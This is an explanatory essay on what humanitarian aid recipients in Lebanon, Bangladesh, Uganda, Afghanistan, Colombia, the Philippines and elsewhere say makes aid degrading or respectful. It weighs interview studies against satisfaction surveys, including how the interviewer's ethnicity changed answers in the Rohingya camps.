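# What aid recipients say makes humanitarian aid degrading or respectful

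## What do recipients mean by dignity, and how has it been studied?

Humanitarian aid helps people who cannot provide for themselves because of war, persecution or disaster. Many recipients distinguish the aid itself from how it is given. In the summer of 2018, a young Syrian woman in Bar Elias, a town in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, told interviewers that accepting aid was not shameful. She said it was her right and the aid was in her name, but the way she received it, and what happened while she did, "may humiliate my dignity". *Dignity and displaced Syrians in Lebanon* (Grandi, Mansour and Holloway, 2018) reports similar complaints from other Syrians.

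The givers include governments, the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, United Nations agencies such as UNHCR (the UN's refugee agency) and the World Food Programme, and a very large number of international and local charities, or non-governmental organisations (NGOs). *Dignity and humanitarian action in displacement* (Mosel and Holloway, 2019) reports that in February 2018 at least 127 organisations and 12 UN agencies were working in the Bangladeshi camps of the Rohingya, a Muslim people whom Myanmar's army had driven out. A "recipient" is anyone who receives aid, or who is eligible for it and has to deal with the givers, even if nothing has arrived yet. Many recipients are refugees, who had to leave their country, or internally displaced people (IDPs), who had to leave home but stayed within their country. Others are poor households that never moved.

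For most of the twentieth century, aid was typically food. Food, blankets and building materials are in-kind aid, meaning goods rather than money. A voucher is paper or electronic credit that works only for certain goods or in certain shops. A cash transfer is money that recipients spend as they choose. These terms are not always used consistently. *Dignity in displacement* (Holloway and Grandi, 2018), a review of earlier writing on the subject, counts an electronic card for Karen refugees in Thailand as cash, but the card was really a voucher because it bought only approved foods from approved traders.

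Whatever form aid takes, there is rarely enough for everyone, so organisations use rules and procedures, called targeting, to decide who gets it. In Lebanon, they came to rely on a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from traits an outsider can observe, such as family size or housing.

### Inherent worth and felt dignity

For lawyers and philosophers, dignity is usually the worth that every person has by being human. The idea owes most to Immanuel Kant, who held that anything with a price can be replaced by something equivalent but a person cannot, and that nobody may therefore use a person merely as a means.

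Worth of that kind cannot be lost. An aid worker who screams at a woman in a crowd wrongs her but does not reduce that worth. She may still say she has lost her dignity without being mistaken, because she means felt dignity, which is her own judgement of whether others treated her as having worth. Felt dignity rises and falls and may differ between two people in the same crowd, and researchers can ask people about it.

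The people who wrote the humanitarian charters never settled which of these they meant by dignity. The delegates who drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 agreed that human dignity was inherent and worth upholding, but not on what it consisted of or where it came from. Holloway and Grandi recount how Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the commission, ended the argument and cut any wording that favoured one philosophical position. Everyone could accept the undefined word that remained, and aid organisations adopted it. The Sphere Project's handbook, which sets minimum standards for disaster response, derives the right to assistance from a right to life with dignity, but does not explain how anyone could measure whether a programme has upheld that dignity. Governments that fund aid, including Sweden's and Britain's, also ask for dignity without specifying what it means.

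Because dignity is so often left undefined, people can use the word to support opposite positions. Holloway and Grandi found one writer who condemned long confinement in refugee camps as a deprivation of dignity, and a camp-management handbook that defended camps on the grounds that they secure it. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin concluded that the concept was useless and that more precise ones, such as privacy or respect for autonomy, could replace it. Holloway and Grandi prefer to keep it vague so that organisations can adapt it to each place. One of the few definitions they found in an aid manual, from ActionAid Australia, describes dignity as a feeling of power over one's own decisions, of self-worth and of being respected by others.

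The other way to define dignity is to ask recipients what it means to them. In *Exploring dignity in the context of displacement*, a study of Rohingya and displaced Afghans, Kamruzzaman, Williams and colleagues (2022) argue that most traditional theories of dignity either leave out lived experience or make assumptions about it.

### Asking people in six countries

The Humanitarian Policy Group, a research team at the Overseas Development Institute in London, spent two years studying what displaced people mean by dignity. It ran two long studies, of Rohingya in Bangladesh and Syrians in Lebanon, and commissioned four short ones from local researchers. *Dignity in displacement* (Holloway, 2019), which has the same main title as the literature review, collects the short studies. Mosel and Holloway report totals of 247 individual interviews with displaced people, 36 group discussions and 100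 interviews with people involved in the response, mostly aid staff.

| People | Individual interviews | Group discussions | Staff interviews | Local words for dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghans around Jalalabad | 6 | 3 | 2 | *haisi-yath*, *wiqar*, *arzakhth* |
| Rohingya in Bangladesh | 75 | 11 | 21 | *ijjot*, *maan-shomman* |
| Colombians in Medellín | 6 | 4 | 5 | *dignidad* |
| Syrians in Lebanon | 59 | 14 | 39 | *karama* |
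| Filipinos from around Marawi | 76 | 0 | 33 | *maratabat*, *pagadatan* |
| South Sudanese, mainly in Uganda | 25 | 4 | 0 | *twöit*, *kuga ba 'borik* |

The researchers translated "dignity" carefully because so much depended on the word. In Bangladesh, they checked two Rohingya terms with native speakers, tested them in pilot interviews and then used both. *Ijjot*, from Arabic, came up more often than *maan-shomman*, from Sanskrit. With Syrians, the word *karama* caused no difficulty, although Holloway and Grandi had warned that it might make people uncomfortable because it also suggests national pride, honour and women's chastity. It had been common in Syrian slogans and art since the 2011 uprising, and Grandi and colleagues never had to explain it.

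Interviews like these are good evidence of what sort of thing people mean by dignity, but poor evidence of how common each meaning is. The Afghan study rests on 24 people, three of them women, and the interviewer was a man. In Lebanon, the team found people by canvassing and through other interviewees, so the sample was not random. About a dozen people declined, some because they had "no dignity left to speak about". UNHCR organised three of the Lebanese group interviews, which raises the risk of courtesy bias, the tendency to give answers that please the interviewer or protect one's access to aid. However, the team did ask 20 of the Syrians to comment on its first findings.

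### Respect, self-reliance and what each people added

Respect came up everywhere. For the Rohingya it meant polite speech and a proper greeting, and it applied to recipients as well as aid workers. One man said that his people would be kind to aid workers even when the workers were not, because giving aid is not always easy. Displaced Colombians were more bitter, and their complaint was close to Kant's objection to using people as means. They looked at the cars and clothes of international staff and concluded that their own misery was paying for them: "We live like this to make them eat well and stay in hotels".

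For Syrians and South Sudanese, disrespect came mostly from the society around them. When Grandi and colleagues asked Syrians general questions about dignity, only a quarter of those interviewed individually mentioned aid agencies. Interviewees talked much more about landlords, employers, neighbours and security officers. The project's findings on dignity are therefore only partly a judgement of aid.

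The other common theme was self-reliance, which means providing for oneself and one's family. Aid is in tension with this part of dignity, even when it is given politely. An elderly man from the Kuku people of South Sudan told Leben Moro, who wrote the South Sudanese chapter in Holloway, that a Kuku wants to *ngingira*, to sweat, and then enjoy the fruits of the work. Syrians spoke of independence. Lebanon lets them work only in farming, building and cleaning, so a 25-year-old graduate in pharmaceutical science had to register as an agricultural worker. When an officer pressed her for her real profession, she felt frightened and insulted.

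Beyond these two themes the answers diverged:

- Rohingya included religious practice, above all *purdah*, the veiling of women and their seclusion from men outside the family. Some women recalled having to unveil at checkpoints in Myanmar.
- Syrians talked about rights. Almost three-quarters of Syrians in Lebanon had no valid residency papers in 2017, and many thought dignity impossible without the standing of a citizen.
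- Colombians wanted justice. Official status as a displaced person opens the way to government aid, but it also carries a stigma, since many Colombians suspect the displaced of having brought it on themselves. The state gives those who return home a "letter of dignity". Many find it too general to clear anybody's name.
- In Marawi, a Muslim city in the southern Philippines where the army fought militants for five months in 2017, people spoke of honour. *Maratabat* combines rank, pride and sensitivity about both. Prosperous traders who had left home expecting to be away for three days would not ask for food alongside others. Pride of this kind lowers take-up, the share of people who accept or collect the aid on offer.

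These differences are partly cultural, but Mosel and Holloway also tie the answers to what each group had lost. The Rohingya had suffered for their religion, and the Syrians had lost their rights. The project cannot separate culture from circumstance because it studied most of these groups in only one situation each. People in the same place also disagreed. Around Jalalabad, Wali Mohammad Kandiwal's two dozen respondents variously identified dignity with personal identity, education, a good income, access to rights, respect and wealth.

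### Whose dignity

Dignity can belong to a group as well as to a person. Rohingya interviewees mostly described it as something a community shares, perhaps because their persecutors had attacked them as a community. Syrians more often meant the dignity of the individual, though one woman in the Bekaa Valley said her own humiliation had felt like the humiliation of all Syrians. In Marawi, dignity was both individual and collective, and an insult to one member of a clan is felt by the whole clan.

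One of Kandiwal's interviewees remembered a young widow who, with no other adult at home, went to a community leader's house to collect aid in front of a crowd. People accused her of damaging her whole family's dignity. The brother-in-law she was supposed to marry refused to marry her, and it took more than four years to change his mind. An organisation that asked her only whether its staff were polite would not have learned about this.

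Men and women differed less than one might expect in what they meant by dignity. Mosel and Holloway report no differences in Lebanon or the Philippines, and in Bangladesh *purdah* mattered to men as well as women. Colombia was the exception, though the evidence there comes from 30 people in one city. Women there connected dignity with character and value, while men connected it with earning a living and taking part in public life. Women saw food aid as an urgent need, but men saw it as a sign of their own failure to provide.

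Even where people mean the same thing by dignity, different things can threaten it, so one programme may not suit everybody. Ica Fernandez's Philippine chapter in Holloway cites an unpublished report that donors' preference for enrolling women in aid and work programmes had partly tarnished men's *maratabat* as heads of households.

### How aid arrives, and what is in the package

The project's central claim is that recipients care more about how aid is given than what is given. In all six countries, people complained about queues. They wanted to know how organisations chose recipients, and they wanted staff to speak to them face to face. Most of them liked cash, but it kept its advantage only if it was given respectfully.

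This claim has considerable merit, but it is narrower than it seems. It describes what people stressed when asked about dignity, a word that already suggests how people are treated. Nobody asked them to choose between a larger ration from a rude clerk and a smaller one from a polite clerk. One Syrian woman said she would give up every luxury in life for respect, but she did not actually face that choice.

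Recipients also linked dignity to what aid provided. A former chief in a Ugandan camp, whose hut was crumbling under termites, asked Moro how he could feel that he was somebody there. Displaced people from Marawi said that months of rice, noodles and tinned food were not dignified, and sold the food to buy vegetables and fish. Around Jalalabad, one discussion group's best example of aid that preserved dignity was a water tank with pipes, because women no longer had to leave the house for water, a benefit that did not depend on how aid workers behaved.

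Mosel and Holloway themselves make an exception for goods that offend. Aid organisations gave Rohingya women at the Bangladeshi border "dignity kits", packs of personal items that included pieces of white cloth. No Rohingya wanted to wear the cloth because it looked like the *kafan*, the Muslim burial shroud, and many of the women had just watched relatives die.

Around Marawi, food deliveries for Muslims contained tinned pork, and clothing packs had no headscarves or veils. In Jalalabad, where women stay indoors for most of the day, one organisation put up iron shelters, although wooden ones would have been adequate. Summer temperatures there reach 40 to 45°C, so nobody could stay inside the iron shelters.

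None of these things is degrading in itself, since white cloth is useful and tinned pork is food. Such goods plausibly hurt recipients for the same reason a rude clerk does, which is that they show the giver didn't try to find out who would receive them. If so, the exception fits the rule fairly well. The iron shelters fit it less well, since an unbearably hot room is bad no matter who chose it or why.

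### Two expectations that failed

The researchers expected recipients to find the response more dignified where aid staff shared their understanding of dignity, but the two long studies showed the opposite.

In Lebanon, aid staff and Syrians largely agreed on what dignity meant. Both talked about rights, respect and independence, although staff tended to say "protection" and "choice". Most Syrians still found the humanitarian response undignified. They disagreed with staff about what fairness required, and some had been treated rudely. They were also comparing their lives with those they had in Syria before the war, where they had legal standing, their own professions, and free schools and clinics. No aid organisation could restore that, especially when the 2017 appeal for Lebanon was only 45% funded.

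In Bangladesh, aid staff described dignity in terms of basic needs, protection and participation, while Rohingya refugees described it in terms of mutual respect, religion and work. The refugees still felt that the humanitarian response put their dignity first. Mosel and Holloway attribute this largely to the end of the persecution and the refugees' freedom to practise their religion.

The comparison between the two countries shows that a shared understanding is neither enough to make aid feel dignified nor strictly necessary, but the countries differ in too many ways to show that it is worthless. The comparison also suggests that recipients' ratings may reflect what they have escaped or lost at least as much as anything the provider did, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use felt dignity to grade providers.

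The interviews did not support the other expectation, that local staff will treat people with more respect because they know them. Supporters of "localisation", the policy of shifting money and control from international organisations to local ones, often assume this. Most Rohingya could not read the names on the aid they received, and many thought that all NGOs were the same. Syrians distinguished between kind and rude employees far more than between kinds of organisation. When they did compare organisations, they tended to suspect the local ones of favouritism. A man in Bar Elias described a Lebanese aid worker whose sister came to a distribution dressed like a camp resident, collected her share, changed her clothes and came back for another.

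Recipients praised local organisations for knowing their customs, for instance by serving meals to break the Ramadan fast. Colombians valued local staff for similar knowledge, but thought they were more likely than foreigners to judge people by where they came from and which side they had supported. Foreigners seemed more neutral but also more like tourists, and people called their visits a "parade of vests" after the logos on their clothing.

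This does not show that local and international providers are equally respectful. Grandi and colleagues say their fieldwork could neither prove nor disprove a difference between them, because few Lebanese organisations in the response existed before 2012 and the international ones had mostly Lebanese staff. The problem may be the word "local". Bangladeshis are local to Bangladesh, but to a Rohingya refugee they are the hosts, with their own grievances about wages, prices and land. One Rohingya man said that Bangladeshi staff talked to his people the way Burmese soldiers had.

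Some recipients asked for staff from among themselves. A man in Arsal, in northern Lebanon, wanted organisations to hire Syrians for at least half their staff, because they had been through the same things and would understand. But international NGOs in Lebanon must fill 90% of their posts with Lebanese nationals, and Syrians have to compete with all other foreigners for the rest.

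## How many recipients say they are treated with respect, and can the answers be trusted?

Most of the numbers on how many recipients feel respected come from Ground Truth Solutions, an international NGO that surveys people in crises about the aid they get. The six-country interviews with displaced people do not provide such numbers. Ground Truth Solutions asks people in many countries the same question, "Do aid providers treat you with respect?" They choose one of five answers, scored from 1 to 5: "not at all", "not very much", "somewhat", "mostly yes" and "yes completely".

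### The figures

Ground Truth Solutions' *Grand Bargain* (2019) covers interviews with 4,971 people in seven countries in the second half of 2018. The title refers to a 2016 agreement in which donors and aid organisations promised more and better aid. Interviewers spoke to people in person, except in Somalia, where they phoned them. The mean score was 3.8 for respect, but only 2.4 for whether aid was helping people become self-reliant.

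Countries varied a good deal around that 3.8 across Ground Truth Solutions' reports *Afghanistan* (2019), *Survey of refugees and humanitarian staff in Lebanon* (2018) and *Uganda* (2019).

| Country | People surveyed | Answers | Mean | How they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | IDPs, returned refugees and Pakistani refugees | 586 | 3.9 | Over 85% felt mostly or always respected |
| Lebanon | Syrian and Palestinian refugees | 847 | 3.6 | 66% felt respected |
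| Uganda | South Sudanese refugees | 599 | 3.1 | At least 37% said "not at all" or "not very much" |

In Haiti, most people surveyed in 2017 did not feel respected, but most of those surveyed a year later did. Ground Truth Solutions links the change to the aid response, which had become more organised since the first months after Hurricane Matthew. So recipients do sometimes say they are not respected, and their answers can change over time.

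The Ugandan report's summary says that the majority of refugees feel respected, but the mean score of 3.1 is weak support for that claim. Scores ranged from 2.9 in the Kiryandongo settlement to 3.4 in Bidi Bidi. Interviewers asked 219 people who had given one of the two lowest answers why they had done so, and people could give several reasons. The most common were poor relationships with staff (29%), delays and disorganisation (26%), staff ignoring their opinions (20%), and verbal abuse and mistreatment (19%). Aid staff in Uganda were much more positive, with 92% thinking that humanitarian staff treated refugees with respect.

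Later rounds look broadly similar, although the published summaries are vaguer. Ground Truth Solutions' annual report for 2021, *Against the tide*, says people still felt respected "by and large". The summary of *Less of the Same*, a Trumanitarian podcast episode about Ground Truth Solutions' report for 2025, calls Chad a "positive outlier" where communities feel respected and able to give feedback. It gives no percentage, and if Chad is an outlier, answers in other countries were presumably worse.

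### Two pictures of the same places

These figures are hard to reconcile with the interviews. The 2018 survey found that two thirds of refugees felt respected. But Grandi and colleagues interviewed Syrians in Lebanon a few months before it appeared, and their report, subtitled "There is no karama here", has a section on degrading treatment. Around Jalalabad, Kandiwal heard about the widow disgraced for collecting aid. Yet in Nangarhar, the Afghan province that contains the city, the mean score for respect was 4.2 from 59 answers, one of the highest in the country.

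The two kinds of study seem to conflict partly because they asked about different things. "There is no karama here" is about life in Lebanon as a whole, including landlords and employers, and someone who agrees with it may still find the staff at an aid distribution polite. But many of the stories are about aid workers, and the difference in questions doesn't explain those.

### Courtesy and fear

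The refugees in Lebanon criticized aid in general, which suggests they weren't just telling surveyors what they thought surveyors wanted to hear. 79% said aid did not cover their most important needs, and 73% said it did not really reach those who needed it most.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because courtesy could easily raise the score for respect without raising the others. Telling an interviewer that the aid is too small is also a way of asking for more, but complaining that the staff are rude means accusing particular people, who may be the interviewer's colleagues as far as the respondent knows.

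A better test came from the Rohingya camps in Bangladesh in early 2021. Miles, Els and Ramizova (2022), in *The role of interviewer ethnicity on survey responses*, compared 717 interviews by Rohingya with 639 by Bangladeshis. Both groups of interviewers used the same 40 questions in the same five camps, at randomly generated locations. Ground Truth Solutions' *For Rohingya, trust begins with who is asking the questions* (2021), an earlier brief on the same study, gives the share of people who said yes:

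| What people said yes to | Rohingya interviewer | Bangladeshi interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Bangladeshi aid workers speak rudely to Rohingya in the last month | 32% | 2% |
| Saw Bangladeshi aid workers physically threaten Rohingya in the last month | 17% | 0% |
| Saw Rohingya aid workers speak rudely to Rohingya in the last month | 19% | 5% |
| Sell food they do not eat | 56% | 18% |
| Would take a sensitive problem to an aid organisation | 32% | 82% |

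The gap was just as striking for the quality of services. Between 63% and 87% of those who spoke to a Rohingya interviewer rated education, food, health and shelter services bad or very bad. Most of those who spoke to a Bangladeshi rated them good or very good. (The paper's abstract counts 36 questions with a significant difference, but its own results leave 34.)

Differences in training or language could also explain this. The Rohingya interviewers had extra training in open-ended interviewing, and the Bangladeshi interviewers normally speak Chittagonian, a dialect related to Rohingya but with different words for many important concepts. However, the two groups recorded much the same answers when they asked whether people could borrow food or money from neighbours. Misunderstanding should have affected those answers too, whereas courtesy towards Bangladeshis should not have.

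People may also have exaggerated to interviewers from their own community, since nobody independently observed how aid workers behaved. But they admitted to selling food, which could embarrass them, and that is some evidence that they were answering candidly. Miles and colleagues are probably right to place more trust in the answers given to Rohingya interviewers.

One can't subtract thirty percentage points from every other survey's result, because relations between the Rohingya and their Bangladeshi hosts are strained, and aid workers and interviewers there often come from the host population. *Who's asking?*, a study by Claire Adida and colleagues of survey data from 14 African countries, found that people answer interviewers of their own ethnic group differently. The size of the effect varied a lot and was largest for questions explicitly about ethnicity and in countries where ethnicity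 matters most. *Familiar faces, honest answers*, an experiment with roughly 900 owners of very small businesses, found that already knowing the interviewer made little difference to most answers. But the business owners weren't being asked to judge anyone who gave them food, so the result is only limited evidence that aid recipients answer candidly.

The earlier survey figures from Bangladesh deserve the most suspicion. REACH's *Participation of Rohingya Enumerators in Data Collection Activities* (2019) notes that organisations in the camps had until then mostly used Bangladeshi interviewers.

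It is hard to tell whether recipients give favourable answers out of fear of losing aid or out of politeness. Ground Truth Solutions suggests that recipients have reason to praise services so that providers favour them, and to hide anything incriminating, such as selling rations. The answers about selling food fit this explanation well, but they also fit embarrassment about selling a gift. Researchers could test for fear by convincingly assuring a random half of respondents that nothing they said could affect their aid, then comparing the two halves' answers.

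Whatever the motive, an organisation that received few complaints and then sent Bangladeshi interviewers to ask whether people felt able to complain would have found that 82% said they did (last row of the table). The two reassuring figures would have seemed to confirm each other, but both would have been wrong for the same reason.

To tell whether independent surveys escape the problem, we would need to compare answers to the same question when an aid agency asks it and when an outsider does. The Bangladeshi study is the closest available, but Ground Truth Solutions, an outsider, was responsible for both halves. Its independence did not make the Bangladeshi interviewers' results more candid. Recipients may not notice such independence anyway, since many Rohingya thought that all NGOs were the same. Ground Truth Solutions is also not completely independent. In *Against the tide*, the organisation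 says that it depends on the goodwill of the people who coordinate aid in each country, and that in one unnamed country their control hindered its work.

### Low expectations

A person who expects to be shouted at may call an indifferent clerk respectful. Such answers would be sincere but hard to interpret, because someone who has fled an army might rate the same treatment higher than someone who used to have a profession and access to a free clinic.

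The contrast between the Rohingya and the Syrians was one hint of this. Ground Truth Solutions' *Listening is Not Enough* (2022) quotes a woman in Somalia who thought recipients should get to vote on decisions but doubted they would, because "It's their money". People who regard aid as the giver's property will probably ask less of the giver than people who say it is theirs by right, as the young woman in Bar Elias did.

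None of this measures how much recipients' expectations affect their scores, but two inexpensive tests could help. Ground Truth Solutions already asks many refugees whether they know their rights, so it could check whether those who say yes give lower scores for respect. Interviewers could also describe the same imaginary encounter with an aid worker to everyone and ask how respectful it was. If Afghans and Syrians rated it differently, comparing their raw survey scores would be a mistake.

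### People missing from the samples

Ground Truth Solutions was unlikely to survey people whom aid organisations had turned away or never found. Across the seven countries, it chose places where organisations were delivering aid, mostly camps and settlements. In Lebanon and Uganda, it surveyed only people who had received aid in the previous twelve months. It left out Paktika in Afghanistan for security reasons and Middle Juba in Somalia because of the armed group Al Shabaab.

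Ground Truth Solutions' *I ask you to involve us* (2025) gives a clearer idea of what such people might say. It reports group discussions held between July and September 2025 in Chad, supposedly a positive example. A refugee in Ouaddaï province said that aid workers "only select certain ethnic groups". In Wadi Fira, a woman said that a household needed at least five people to get a shelter, which didn't help those whose parents had died on the way out of Sudan. A man said that nobody helps you without a *boulama*, an influential person to speak for you.

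These complaints are about being passed over, and people who have hardly met an aid worker may be unable to say whether aid workers are polite. The surveys could therefore measure politeness accurately and still miss much of the indignity that people feel.

How far the gap distorts the headline figure depends on how many people are missing and how they feel. If, for illustration, one in three eligible refugees in Lebanon had received nothing, and only 30% of those felt respected, the overall share who felt respected would fall from 66% to 54%. That is a substantial drop, but the share would fall below half only if more people were missing or fewer of them felt respected.

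### Usual treatment and the worst day

The last explanation applies even if everyone answers sincerely and the survey misses no one. Suppose staff are civil to a woman at eleven distributions and scream at her at the twelfth. She can truthfully answer "mostly yes" to a survey question about respect, but in an hour-long interview about dignity she will talk about the twelfth distribution.

Even if most people feel respected, many can still have bad experiences. If a third of refugees in Lebanon did not feel respected, one would expect about 20 such people among the 59 whom Grandi and colleagues interviewed individually. In Uganda, about 7% of the refugees who answered the question on respect mentioned verbal abuse and mistreatment, and 7% of a settlement would be a large number of people. Some people surveyed in Lebanon said their treatment depended on the employee, as Syrians did in the longer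 interviews.

The Rohingya figures fit this account too. Even among those who spoke to Rohingya interviewers, about two thirds did not report seeing a Bangladeshi aid worker being rude in the past month. The question also asked what people had witnessed, so one guard shouting at a long queue could produce a hundred reports.

This probably explains much of the puzzle in places like Lebanon. It cannot fully explain what happened in the Rohingya camps, because answers there changed depending on who asked the questions, even though the usual treatment was the same.

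### IDinsight's measure of felt dignity

A single question about respect is also a rather crude measure of how people are treated. In Lebanon, 66% felt respected but only 31% trusted aid staff to act in their best interests, so evidently many people took "respect" to mean something like good manners. IDinsight, a research organisation that advises governments and charities, has tried to measure more than this.

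Wein, Lanthorn and Fischer (2022), in *Dignity in Practice*, keep the word "dignity" for inherent worth, but what they want to measure is close to felt dignity. They break respectful treatment into three parts:

- Representation means that people see themselves in those above them in a hierarchy, and feel seen by them. Hiring staff from among recipients, or using someone's preferred name, would help.
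- Agency means having relevant choices, a real chance to consent, and the final say over matters that concern you.
- Equality means that givers treat receivers as having the same moral status as themselves.

A questionnaire based on this would have to ask whether people felt seen, whether they had a real choice, and whether staff treated them as equals. IDinsight says in *Defining and operationalizing 'Dignity'* that it has "developed and validated" such a survey measure, but the announcement gives neither the questions nor any statistics. It mentions three experiments to support the broader claim that decisions about fundraising, design and delivery affect how recipients experience aid, not to show that the questionnaire works.

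Validating the measure would require showing that the questions sort into the three parts, that people give similar answers when asked again and, above all, that scores are lower where observers see worse treatment. The questions may not sort into three parts, because Wein and colleagues list polite speech as an example of representation and polite interaction as an example of equality, so a rude clerk should lower both scores. The measure also has no obvious place for self-reliance. A programme could score perfectly on all three parts and still leave a Kuku farmer with no work to do. And if a Bangladeshi reads out the questions in a Rohingya camp, refugees will give the same courteous answers even to a better questionnaire.

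### What each method can support

Large surveys are most reliable for comparing results collected with the same method. If courtesy inflates the scores in Kiryandongo and Bidi Bidi about equally, the gap between the two settlements is still informative, and so is Haiti's improvement from one year to the next. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because interviewers, expectations and samples all differ, and the absolute scores are the least reliable.

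Researchers can measure how much answers depend on who is asking by assigning interviewers at random, but they would need observers at aid distributions to find the true rate of mistreatment.

Interviews and group discussions can establish that a kind of humiliation happens, how it comes about and why it hurts. A survey with a five-point scale would not have revealed that white cloth looked like a shroud. But a collection of stories, however moving, doesn't show that most recipients feel degraded. In the Lebanon survey, two thirds of refugees who had recently received aid told an interviewer that they felt respected. This doesn't establish that two thirds of all refugees there actually feel that way.

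## What makes the handing out of aid degrading?

People in all six countries Mosel and Holloway studied complained about queuing for aid. An aid queue combines several things that people object to for different reasons, and fixing one often leaves the rest unchanged. Waiting in line isn't degrading in itself, since people queue for buses and at banks without feeling humiliated.

### Lost time

A South Sudanese refugee in Palorinya, a camp in northern Uganda, told Leben Moro that people stood in line all day for food and sometimes got it only the next day, which was particularly hard on pregnant women. In Wali Mohammad Kandiwal's chapter in Holloway, an interviewee near Jalalabad complained that distributions usually began late and that organisers sometimes cancelled them. Displaced Colombians also complained about queuing for cash, which took some of them up to 12 hours.

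Queues persist partly because they cost the provider little. If 500 households each wait four hours and staff spend one minute serving each, recipients spend 2,000 hours and staff a little over eight, but only the staff time appears in the organisation's budget.

Gloria Miranda Ángel, who wrote the Colombian chapter in Holloway, found that displaced people could accept delays and shortages if somebody explained them, because this made them feel included "as equals and as adults". An unexplained wait seems to hurt partly because it suggests that nobody thinks they are owed a reason for the time they lose. Explaining a delay takes little effort, though it doesn't help a pregnant woman who still has to stand and wait.

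### Being seen in line

Pride kept many families from Marawi out of the aid queues, in large part because they did not want to be seen there. "We are ashamed to line up," displaced people told Ica Fernandez. Those who stayed away may still have needed the aid. Wealthier residents often kept their savings in vaults at home, and many older people left millions of pesos behind in houses that later burned or were looted.

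Some people whom the fighting had never touched also joined the queues. Government staff told Fernandez that these areas were poor anyway, so there was no harm in giving rice and tins to anyone desperate enough to queue for hours. Economists sometimes defend waiting on similar grounds, since people who don't need the aid won't bother to queue for it. Around Marawi, poor families did get aid by queuing, but some people who had lost nearly everything stayed away because they minded being seen there. Nobody counted how many went without, or for how long. Others were desperate enough to set aside their pride. One man, displaced first by the siege and then by a typhoon, had to argue with the local welfare office for the card he needed to get aid. He called having to fight for his due an affront to his dignity, but he did it for his family.

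How much it hurts to be seen needing aid seems to depend on the status people had before. At Palorinya in June 2018, refugees waited in long lines under a tree to register, and some of them sat on the ground. There were separate lines for men and women, and refugee helpers to answer questions, but some people still found it demeaning, especially older people who had been used to respect at home. Some displaced women in Colombia felt ashamed to queue because it showed their need in public. An aid worker in Lebanon told Mosel and Holloway that Syrians generally don't want to take anything in front of others.

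If recipients are embarrassed because of who can see them in line, moving the line faster will only shorten the embarrassment. A screened-off site or a side entrance might help more, although none of these studies compared such arrangements.

### Men and women in the same line

South Sudanese women in Uganda found it humiliating to receive hygiene kits along with their food, in front of men and children. The kits were provided in response to a complaint about dignity, because women had said they could not cover themselves properly. Mosel and Holloway don't date these distributions, but Moro places them in the 1990s and reports that organisations then began to hand out the kits separately, with women distributing them, which recipients accepted as appropriate.

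For Rohingya women who observe *purdah*, any aid queue that includes unrelated men is a problem. The Bangladeshi researchers who interviewed them for the Humanitarian Policy Group also distributed aid themselves. After hearing this complaint many times, they set up separate queues for men and women and served the women's queue first so that the women could go home quickly, according to Humanitarian Practice Network's *Dignity and 'localisation'*. They said it was the easiest distribution they had run in the camps, and decided to do the same in future.

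That is the organisers' own judgement of one distribution, and nobody reports how the women rated it. Still, the remedy takes very little to carry out, and the men presumably just waited a little longer.

Separate lines don't help when people have to say aloud why they have come. One international NGO in Bangladesh let people use code words or symbols instead of naming the treatment they wanted, so they did not have to describe sexual violence to strangers.

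### Rough handling and danger

Several Rohingya described shouting, and even blows with sticks, while they waited for aid. Kandiwal heard similar accounts of pushing and hitting around Jalalabad, especially at government distributions. Some of this probably starts as crowd control, when guards have a large crowd and little aid to hand out. If so, having enough aid and guaranteeing everyone a place would prevent some of the blows.

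Danger and indignity often occur together, but they are different complaints. A crush at a gate can injure people even when nobody holds them in contempt, and someone slapped in front of the neighbours may be humiliated but not injured. Some people around Marawi said shame, rather than fear, kept them from queuing.

Gaza in 2025 was at the other extreme. The UN human rights office counted nearly 1,400 people killed while seeking food between late May and the end of July, most of them by the Israeli military, which disputed such counts. The main wrong was that people died, and calling it "undignified aid" would understate it. Politer guards or separate lines for women would not have put it right. People kept coming because they were hungry, so a large turnout is not evidence that a distribution is safe or respectful.

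### Food queues in a rich city at peace

In *Gratitude, resignation and the desire for dignity*, Booth, Begley and colleagues (2018) interviewed 14 people in Perth, Western Australia, who relied on charities for food, half of them for 20 years or more. Perth has no war or camps, so the study helps show how much of the degradation is specific to emergencies.

Recipients talked about queues at length. The lines were long, public and miserable in extreme weather. People jostled for position, and fights broke out over queue-jumping. Volunteers on the food vans left at the first sign of violence, so people nearby tried to calm things down to keep everyone from going hungry. Regulars resented newcomers, such as backpackers and people with homes, who might take food that the regulars needed. Finding food was "a full-time job". One woman, given the name Sandy in the study, walked for two hours or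 took a bus at five in the morning, when pensioners rode free. On the day of her interview she had slept on a park bench until the service opened at nine.

Perth had plenty of food overall. Six of the 14 described an overabundance, and one compared it to the Garden of Eden. People were still afraid of missing out, because the van they were queuing for might run out before they reached the front. Scarcity at the point where food is handed out is apparently enough to make people anxious and suspicious of each other.

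Lost time, exposure and disorder therefore all arise outside emergencies. But Booth and colleagues report no blows or insults from staff, and no objection to men and women sharing a line. Six people said they were grateful for the food and for the staff's non-judgemental attitude. Fourteen people are too few to show that Perth's volunteers never mistreat anyone, and being recruited by a volunteer and interviewed in an office at the charity may have discouraged complaints about staff. But that setting should also have discouraged complaints about the queue, and people made many of those. Rough handling may depend more on the power that staff have over people who can't go elsewhere. In Perth, some people avoided services where they had seen violence, which is hard to do in a camp.

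Even queuing does not shame everyone. Booth and colleagues cite research on Dutch food banks that found such shame, but also a study of Finnish breadlines that described them as places where people make new social connections. Being seen by other people who need aid may be quite different from being seen by neighbours who don't.

### What recipients want from staff

Sandy blamed the queue and not "the people that give you the soup". But she wanted them to ask her, by name, how she was that morning and what she would like, instead of just handing the food over as they do in prison.

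Recipients in emergencies ask for much the same treatment, but some have been treated worse. Kandiwal recorded insults such as "You do not know shame" and "You are always begging". Such remarks blame people for accepting aid, so they hurt in a way that ordinary rudeness does not. The recipients who reported them had met this behaviour both in Pakistan and after returning to Afghanistan, but they hesitated to name the organisations.

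In the Rohingya camps, recipients complained of abuse, demands for bribes and staff who took aid for themselves. According to the Humanitarian Practice Network article, they often found the Bangladeshi army and foreign workers more respectful than Bangladeshi aid staff, even though they had fled soldiers.

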